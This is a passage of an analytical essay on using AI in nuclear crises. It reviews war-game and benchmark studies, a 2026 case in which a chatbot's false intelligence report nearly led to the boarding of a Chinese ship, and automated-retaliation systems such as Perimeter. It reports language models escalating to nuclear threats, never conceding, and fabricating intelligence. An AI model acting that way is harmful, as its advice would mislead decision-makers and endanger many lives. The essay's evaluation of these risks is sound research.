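- a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii

Peters invented these numbers as an illustration. He also imagines the president ordering a commander to respond to a Chinese nuclear attack. The model would calculate which strike was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to provoke full-scale retaliation, and the commander would treat the result as "a single input".

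He concludes that it is irresponsible not to use models if they can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can. Whether they can is hard to test. By a statistician's rule of thumb, if something does not happen in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Planners would therefore need about 150 comparable attacks, none of which led to a nuclear strike on Hawaii, to confirm that the risk was below 2 per cent, and there have been no such attacks. Testers could score a model on ordinary forecasts, such as whether a government will expel diplomats, but a good score would not establish that the model can predict what a leader facing nuclear war would do.

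Leo Keay avoids this problem by giving up on prediction. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, he argues that AI is more useful for mapping many plausible paths through a crisis, so that leaders can see where escalation tends to get out of control. He supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and had it weigh escalation against restraint. He then simulated wars hundreds of times, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually began when one side was about to lose the conventional campaign, well before the state itself was in danger. It mostly stayed limited, and stalemates were more common than victories.

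Keay adds that exercises with human players also suggested that looming conventional defeat is the most likely trigger. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had built insights from such exercises into the simulation. Running the simulation hundreds of times shows in detail what a model tends to write, but if its output rests on the false assumption that limited nuclear wars stay limited, every run will contain the same mistake.

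### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Research on how language models behave in such crises began to attract attention in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game, using one model for all the countries in each game. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to Discover's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack*. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a game about a US-Chinese confrontation near Taiwan. The game offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

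The best-known study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 for his own analysis, but showed the models only descriptions in words. He also gave nuclear-level moves a 5 to 15 per cent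 chance of accidentally turning into something more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew this was unintended.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland.

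| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, only through accidents |

The 95 per cent figure may overstate actual nuclear use. Payne counted every move at or above a certain level, including some that were threats. In one game Claude described a strategic threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

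Threats seldom made the rival back down. It de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves, a category that runs from alerts to strikes, and after 18 per cent of moves above the tactical threshold. In roughly 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight concessions available, even the minimal one. Their most accommodating move was a return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times.

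GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with deadlines. In games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with one, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. Even so, a military that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

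The games also tested how well the models could forecast a rival's next move, the skill Peters wants to use. The models were often good at it. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were wrong by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale. But the models missed some of the moves that mattered most. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. A forecaster can miss such moves and still have a low average error by predicting the many quiet turns well. The rivals were also other language models, which may be easier for a language model to predict than a Chinese leader.

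### Why did the models escalate?

The game's rules partly explain why no model conceded. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its rival held firm was therefore certain to lose territory. Payne is right, though, that the models did not make even symbolic concessions when they were already losing. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the internet forum LessWrong, objects both to this link between aggression and winning and to the forced accidents. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and accidents caused two of the three moves to all-out war.

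A small experiment suggests that the players' goals matter too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, "Red" and "Blue", and set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

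Their result is only partly reassuring. It suggests that language models have no fixed tendency to escalate, but a real military staff nearly always has an objective. An officer is much more likely to ask a model how to stop an invasion than to ask it to set its own goals.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn a distorted picture. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it is compatible with League and Dawson's, because the training texts could shape how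 a model pursues a goal once someone gives it one.

Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models will learn from it. If that works, a hostile government could also publish material to influence the advice its enemies get from these models.

### Asking the same question five times

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models multiple-choice questions instead of using games. It was a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding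 sentences to the text. They gave each prompt to each model five times, shuffling the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

In one escalation scenario, conventional strikes during a war have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. A language model must recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. In a version where China had attacked the United States, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear threat.

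Across all the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model's answers on escalation did not reliably predict its other answers. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

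All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would meet it on only about 44 per cent of prompts (0.85⁵). More worryingly, on 24 per cent of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that the advice varied.

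The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random. Engineers could reduce the randomness, but this would only hide how close the model had been to giving a different answer. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers depended heavily on which country had to decide. In otherwise identical situations, the share of nuclear answers averaged across the models was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. A model meant to predict North Korea's behaviour ought to answer differently from one advising Washington. But a model may rely too heavily on what governments say. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter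 of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A model that relies on this promise could underestimate the danger if China broke it in a war.

Wording mattered for some models. In one version of the prompts, the researchers added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis, changing only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

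### What such tests can show

GPT-5.2 was tested in both of the main studies. It crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation questions. A game offers more chances to cross the threshold than a single question does, which explains some of the gap. But a model with a 2 per cent chance of crossing it each turn would do so in only about 20 per cent (1 − 0.98¹¹) of games lasting 11 turns, the average length with a deadline. Even if a few of the eight games involved only threats, most of the difference must come from how the studies were set up. Neither figure can therefore be taken as the rate at which GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

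Both formats are artificial. Payne's games had a territorial score, while the multiple-choice questions left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Touchent had to present the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. In that game, only one side had nuclear weapons, and using them won the game outright. A military might also meet refusals, and it would want to find them before a crisis.

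The 76 escalation scenarios also have no known correct answers, and specialists would disagree about what a wise leader would do in each. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so it is impossible to say whether agreement on 43 per cent of prompts is worse than a human staff would manage. Researchers could give officers the same scenarios twice, a few weeks apart, and count how often they changed their answers.

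Developers have already released successors to the models in these studies, as Payne expected. Their greater capability does not by itself make them more cautious. A more capable model might find more ways out of a crisis, or it might pursue a badly chosen objective more effectively. A military version would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change its advice. The studies' methods will therefore stay useful for longer than their results, and a military could rerun such tests on its own system after every update.

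A consistency test can disqualify a model even if the questions have no correct answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat once and restraint the next time it is asked the same question, officers should not rely on either answer, even if one is better. Passing the test is much weaker evidence in a model's favor, because a model can give bad advice consistently.

Panda and Reddie object more broadly that games between language models show how the models behave, but very little about how human leaders would act in a nuclear crisis. This is a strong objection to using such games to predict a war, as Peters would like, and a weaker one to Keay's maps of possible paths. The experiments are still relevant to choosing an adviser, because a military that plans to consult a language model needs to know how such models behave.

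### Widening the options or choosing one

Staff can use a model to find possibilities they have missed or to recommend which one to choose. Peters proposes some of both. An estimate of how China might react gives planners several dangers to consider, but a ranking of nuclear strikes by their chance of ending the war is very close to a recommendation, even if the commander calls it only one input.

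Militaries and researchers are already trying the first kind of help in exercises. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played an Arctic crisis against a Russian side run by a commercial AI system, which the organisers had adjusted to reflect Russian priorities and limits on escalation. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the exercise as a test of whether such a system could imitate a state credibly. A model can be useful in this role even if it is wrong about Russia, as long as its moves make the human players think. Panda and Reddie also favour using models to help people consider an adversary's likely responses, write scenarios and search the notes afterwards.

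The inconsistency that makes a model a poor judge can help when staff use it to generate options. Suppose a model suggests a particular way out of a crisis in one run out of five. Asking ten times instead of once raises the chance of seeing the idea from 20 per cent to 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Staff can then reject the idea if it is bad.

However, a longer list of options is not necessarily more balanced. Payne's models chose none of the concessions available to them, and a model that writes the list itself might leave concessions out. Kimball similarly fears that machine-generated options will omit creative ways out of a crisis.

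The follow-up test by Jensen and colleagues offers some evidence against it. They let models reject all the listed answers and propose something else, which the models did in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 others. Most of these 40 proposals were milder variations that combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one included a nuclear element.

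AI could also overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, as Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. Keay imagines AI analysts examining millions of scenarios, but a president might have time to read only one page. If a program decides which scenarios go on that page, it is in effect choosing the president's options, whatever its official role.

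A few rules would reduce these risks. Staff could write their own list of options before they see the model's, so that its first suggestion does not anchor their thinking. They could ask several models, more than once and in different words, and request ways to end the crisis as well as ways to win it. The model would not give probabilities or rank the options. Someone would also have to check every factual claim, because chatbots can invent facts, as one did in 2026 in a case involving a Chinese ship.

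It is not known whether this would improve decisions, but militaries could test it. In an exercise, half the teams would work with a model and half without. Judges who did not know which teams had used a model would count the workable options each team found, and how many of those avoided further escalation. Such a trial would measure how the advice affects people, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tried to do.

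### The six tests for a crisis adviser

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes recommending courses of action as poorly suited to AI, because the task involves complex judgement and has no clear measure of success. The table separates it from two more modest tasks.

| Lin's test | Exploring paths in peacetime | Listing extra options in a crisis | Recommending an option in a crisis |
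|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Partly, since a bad idea could enter a war plan | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes, in business planning | Partly | Partly |
| Time for review | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes, but not under missile attack |
| Ground truth | No, though staff can check facts | Only for whether an option is feasible | No |
| Separable | Yes | Yes, if staff write their own list first | Doubtful once commanders rely on it |
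| Remedy | Yes, staff can discard the result | Yes, until leaders act | None after nuclear use |

The time available to review a model's advice varies widely from one crisis to another. Payne notes that President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which would leave plenty of time to question a model's suggestions. A president with 15 minutes before missiles land would have almost no time to do so.

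Using language models for exploration in peacetime clearly passes four tests, and militaries could reasonably start there. Using them to list options in a crisis passes two, but only if the staff can still do the job without the model. Using them to recommend an option clearly passes none. Even if future models do better on the other tests, they should not make recommendations about nuclear strikes, because the stakes are high and a mistake could not be remedied.

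## A false intelligence report and a Chinese ship, 2026

A language model can affect a crisis even if nobody asks it what to do. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board the ship before officials found the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

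### What CNN's sources described

The analyst started with intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), one of the fuller retellings of CNN's story, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated the report.

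CNN relied on four anonymous sources, who did not all describe the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN that show how many sources supported each detail.

| Detail | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| American forces planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
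| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so they do not independently confirm it. Some also changed it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the error. In CNN's version, the analyst who used the chatbot missed the error, and unnamed "officials" caught it when they looked more closely at the report just before the operation.

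Nobody has publicly explained why those officials looked again, or whether they read the manifest, called Hawaii or questioned the analyst. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the report was "entirely false". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. The chatbot may instead have misread a real item on the manifest, since many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses.

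*AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The chatbot used classified intercepts, so it was probably not an ordinary public website. The distinction may not matter much, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

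The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

### Shanahan's warning about false confidence

Months before the incident, in September 2025, Shanahan warned that the spread of AI across military and intelligence systems could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A decision on nuclear use draws on many systems outside nuclear command, such as programs that pick out objects in surveillance images or language models that help staff analyse a mission. Each can add an error, but the leader sees only the finished assessment. In a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped it.

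He concedes that some of these small effects may be no worse than the errors people made before AI, but he worries that they will add up unnoticed.

A familiar format can create false confidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 ship in 100 on a certain route carries nuclear components. A careful analyst correctly identifies 90 per cent of those ships and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the others. The chance that an accusation is right is then 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48 per cent. If a chatbot finds as many guilty ships but wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the innocent ones, the chance falls to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. The two reports would look identical, so a commander who did not know about the chatbot would put the chance at 48 per cent, nearly six times too high.

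Adversaries could exploit this. Shanahan expects them to fake recordings of leaders, or to use language models to write disinformation that distorts the signs analysts watch for. The chatbot in the ship case drew partly on public information, which a hostile government could plant, although nothing suggests that one did.

The incident supports Shanahan's claim that an AI error in ordinary intelligence work can reach commanders unnoticed and lead them to act. It is weaker evidence for his further claim that such an error could influence a nuclear decision, because CNN's sources described a conventional operation and the published accounts mention no change in the alert level of nuclear forces.

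"Almost started a war" is also one person's judgement. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. AI played no part in this mistake. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and the two governments quarrelled but did not fight. However, China had agreed to that search, whereas an armed boarding during a war could have led to shooting.

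### Lin's satellites

A similar danger arises without a false report in Lin's scenario, in which an AI system attacks satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The system does what its commanders authorised, but the enemy cannot see the system's instructions and may conclude that an attack on its nuclear deterrent has begun.

Better fact-checking would not prevent this, because the system could identify every target correctly. Someone would have to know that a satellite had a second role and have the authority to leave it alone. Human planners could overlook the second role too, but an AI system could attack before anyone had reviewed its choice. Destroying a satellite is also irreversible, unlike sending a boarding party, which can turn back at the last minute.

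Shanahan expects that enforcing what an AI agent must not do will be much harder than directing it towards specific tasks, though he considers both kinds of limit essential. As a safeguard, commanders could therefore give the system a short list of satellites it may attack, instead of forbidding it to attack nuclear ones and relying on it to recognise them. The enemy might respond by moving more conventional work onto the satellites it expected to be off the list.

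### Did human review work?

The Maritime Executive calls the ship incident "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time. People stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, as supporters of keeping a human in the loop want people to do.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, sees the incident as evidence that human oversight guarantees little. People had at least two earlier chances to catch the mistake. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's conclusion before circulating it, and commanders could have questioned the report before aircraft took off. If China had noticed the preparations, it might have reacted before the officials called them off.

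Both readings are partly right, because human review prevented the boarding but did not stop a false report from setting forces in motion. One success is also weak evidence of how often review works. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before but gave no public count. Even a complete list of known cases would make review seem better than it is, because an error that nobody caught would still look like good intelligence.

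The officials also had advantages they would lack in a nuclear crisis. A cargo ship is slow and the Americans could choose when to board it, whereas a president facing a missile attack might have 15 minutes to decide how to respond. But the officers who dismissed the false alarm of November 1979 could compare NORAD's display with direct sensor data, while readers of the ship report had only a single finished document. The surest way to check it was to look inside the ship, the dangerous step the report was supposed to justify.

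### Did people trust the machine too much?

Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. The term may fit the analyst, although the published accounts do not reveal whether the analyst ignored contrary evidence, was short of time or was careless. It does not fit the commanders well, because they apparently did not know a chatbot was involved. They trusted a colleague and a familiar format. Training them to be wary of machines would not have helped unless someone had also told them that a machine had identified the cargo.

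Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who do not question where their data come from or explain how uncertain they are. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it. Her account is plausible, but nobody has published error rates for intelligence reports written with and without chatbots.

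Keating also cites a long-standing observation that automation reduces the total number of errors but raises the share that people cause. This alone is not evidence of automation bias. If machines caused 80 errors a year and people caused 20, and better machines reduced the 80 to 10, the human share would rise from 20 to 67 per cent even though people performed exactly as before.

The experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick is better evidence, because its participants followed an automated aid's wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Evidence from recent wars is harder to interpret. Keating recounts a report in the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system meant to identify Hamas targets, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. If the report is accurate, having a person approve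 each target was a poor safeguard, but the report does not establish why. The soldiers may have trusted the system too much, or their commanders may have given them too little time or accepted the errors.

The bombing of a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war is even weaker evidence. The strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled command system, probably led to it, and that questions remain about the system's role. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. This pace does not prove that nobody had time to check the targets, because many teams could have shared the work or reviewed them in advance. Outdated data can also mislead a careful reviewer who has no newer information. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, has since changed the software so that it rechecks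 the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

Shanahan warns that too little trust in machines could be "equally calamitous" in a nuclear setting. An officer who remembers the Chinese ship might dismiss the next AI-assisted warning even if it is true.

### Would rules for nuclear command have covered this case?

Rules that cover only nuclear command would not have applied, because the analyst worked for Special Operations Command, the question was about a ship's cargo, and the planned response was a conventional boarding. The United States would have kept its promise of human control over nuclear weapons even if the boarding had led to a war with China.

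Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule would not have covered this case either, because it applies only to assessments that support the development of nuclear options. But he also wants governments to study how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions, and to map those influences for senior leaders, from the most likely to the most dangerous.

Lin's six tests might well have approved the analyst's use of the chatbot. Companies use similar tools to read shipping documents. The analyst apparently had time to review the answer, could compare it with the manifest and could have done the job without AI. The command could also withdraw a false report until someone acted on it. The use fails only the test of stakes, and an official applying the tests in advance would probably have seen a routine question about cargo.

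*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's general principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, and personnel to use appropriate judgement. But CNN found that organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to spread AI faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy that aims to give leading models to all three million of the department's military and civilian personnel, at every level of classification. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind a rival such as China. With that many users, even rare errors would occur regularly. If 1 person in 100 wrote one report a week with a chatbot, and 1 report in 1,000 contained a serious error that its writer missed, about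 30 such reports would circulate every week.

A rule that covered the ship incident would have to apply to all intelligence reports. It could require the writer to mark each finding that depends on AI and link it to the original document. A blanket "AI-assisted" label would be less useful, because it would soon appear on nearly every report and readers would stop noticing it. In this case, readers needed to know that AI had identified the cargo, but not that it had formatted the text.

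The military could also require someone outside the analyst's office to check the original intelligence before any armed action against a nuclear-armed state. That check would take time, and a real shipment might occasionally get away. These drawbacks seem minor when the target is a slow cargo ship, but commanders chasing a target that could disappear within minutes would have a stronger case for an exception.

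## Automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and proposals for an American one

A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war may want fewer human checks on its weapons, because even a large arsenal may go unused if nobody survives to order a launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure it could still retaliate. Two American analysts want the United States to have a similar system, and their proposals are a good test of Lin's statement that nobody seriously wants to hand the launch decision to a machine.

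### How Perimeter worked

Thompson (2009), an American journalist, wrote the best-known account after speaking to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had helped to build the system. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* both retell it. Perimeter went through four steps:

1. A senior official switched it on during a crisis. It lay mostly dormant the rest of the time.
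2. A network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors found one, the system checked whether it could still reach the war room of the General Staff, the Soviet high command. If it could, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to order a counterattack.
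4. If the line was dead, the system transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described how the order would then reach the missiles. A buried low-frequency antenna would send it to rockets up to 600 miles away that carried radio transmitters. During a 30-minute flight over the Soviet missile fields, these rockets would broadcast the launch order and unlock codes to the nuclear missiles, which would fire without any action by their local crews. In a test that American intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984, a communications rocket flew from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order to a silo-based missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

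Thompson describes the system as only semi-automatic, because one person had to switch it on and another had to decide whether to launch. But Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was fully automated. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that experts described Perimeter as entirely automatic for years and still disagree about it. Thompson's and Blair's accounts both rely on insiders, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. It may also have changed since. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it.

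The disagreement matters because an officer is a safeguard only if able to refuse, rather than just turning keys on instruction. But even Thompson's officer would have had very little information. The sensors would register an explosion, the line to Moscow would be silent, and the officer would have no obvious way to find out why. There would be a human in the loop, but not meaningful human control.

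### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviet leaders have not yet announced it. The real Soviet leaders did not announce Perimeter either, because they were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), was more interested in a further reason, that the Soviets built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves".

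In theory, a leader who trusts Perimeter has less reason to launch on warning. If radar operators report incoming missiles, the leader can switch the system on and wait. If the report is a false alarm, Perimeter detects no explosions and does not launch. If the attack is real, retaliation will follow even if the leader dies. Used this way, Perimeter would make a mistake like the false alarm of November 1979 less dangerous, because simulated missiles would not trigger its seismic sensors.

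It would have brought its own risks. Its two main conditions, an explosion and a broken link, are not independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that during a crisis the sensors would wrongly report a nuclear attack 1 time in 10,000, and the link would fail by chance 1 time in 100. If the two faults are unrelated, they coincide 1 time in 1,000,000. But an explosion at a munitions depot near a command post might affect both the sensors and the cables. If half the events that caused false reports also cut the link, the risk would rise to 1 in 20,000. An accidental explosion of one of the country's own warheads would be worse, since the sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion and the system would treat it as an attack.

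### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are taking away a president's time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact, and a stealthy cruise missile might arrive without any warning. Such weapons could kill the leadership or destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. Lowther and McGiffin fear that an enemy who believed this might decide that a first strike was worth the risk.

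Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies. The United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways, so that enough would survive an attack. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they would face the same shortage of time and might agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in all three and offer AI as a fourth option. They are less committed to it than their title suggests. They call AI "no panacea" and write that their main concern is the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever remedy the country chooses.

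In their first article, however, Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response from the approved list, and direct the forces to carry it out. They stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of the threat.

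In a sequel, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) add detail and some safeguards. Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, they write, and might have less than ten minutes to make a decision they had never practised. A newly elected president would therefore go through a comprehensive set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack, leaving the decision to the president. In automatic mode, it would select the response and authorise it itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy.

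Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general-purpose AI for automated retaliation. They prefer narrow programs for separate tasks, such as judging whether a heat signature comes from a missile. Several algorithms of different designs would do each task, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

| | Perimeter (Thompson) | Perimeter (Blair) | American system, manual | American system, automatic |
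|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with leaders | The same | Signs of an incoming attack | Signs of an incoming attack |
| Who chooses the response | The duty officer decides whether to launch | Nobody, after the General Staff switches it on | The president, with a reminder of earlier choices | The president, perhaps years earlier |
| What gives the final order | The duty officer | The machine, with a small crew | The president | The machine |

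The automatic mode would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one important way. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leaders before it could fire. The American system could fire while the incoming missiles were still in the air and the president was alive and reachable, so it would amount to automated launch on warning.

Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some errors, but not if all of them received the same false data. Lowther and McGiffin would reduce that danger by keeping the present rule that both satellites and radar must confirm a launch. The rule that a person must resolve disagreements creates another difficulty, because conflicting readings are most likely in a real war, when sensors are failing and an enemy is trying to deceive them. The person might then have only a few minutes to decide, or might be dead.

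### Is Lin right that nobody proposes this?

Lin's statement is correct if it means that nobody wants a chatbot to decide, unprompted, whether to start a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin do not propose that, and they would say the president makes the decision in advance.

This defence covers part of what a president now decides. A launch order requires a judgement about what is happening, a choice of response and a decision to go ahead. The American dead hand would leave the choice of response to the president, but in automatic mode a machine would judge what was happening, and nobody would decide at the time whether to go ahead. A president who had chosen a response to "a limited Russian strike on missile silos" might hesitate if the Russian leader had just telephoned to say that the launch was an accident. The system would not wait unless its designers had provided for such a call. Field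 (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the first proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button", which is a fair description of automatic mode.

Lowther and McGiffin together have decades of experience in the American nuclear enterprise, and the US Air Force's Air University published their first article. But there is no public sign that the government has taken up their proposal. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former official, recalls suggesting at the White House in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials thought the idea strange and asked why anyone would do such a thing. Lin is therefore right about American policy, as far as outsiders can tell, but wrong if he means that no qualified person has argued for such a system.

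McGuire's view leaves more room for automation than Lin's. He insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that once they are in use, AI will probably make many decisions, possibly including some about further use. By that standard, a system that retaliates after a real attack might be acceptable, but if it responded to a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

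### What critics say

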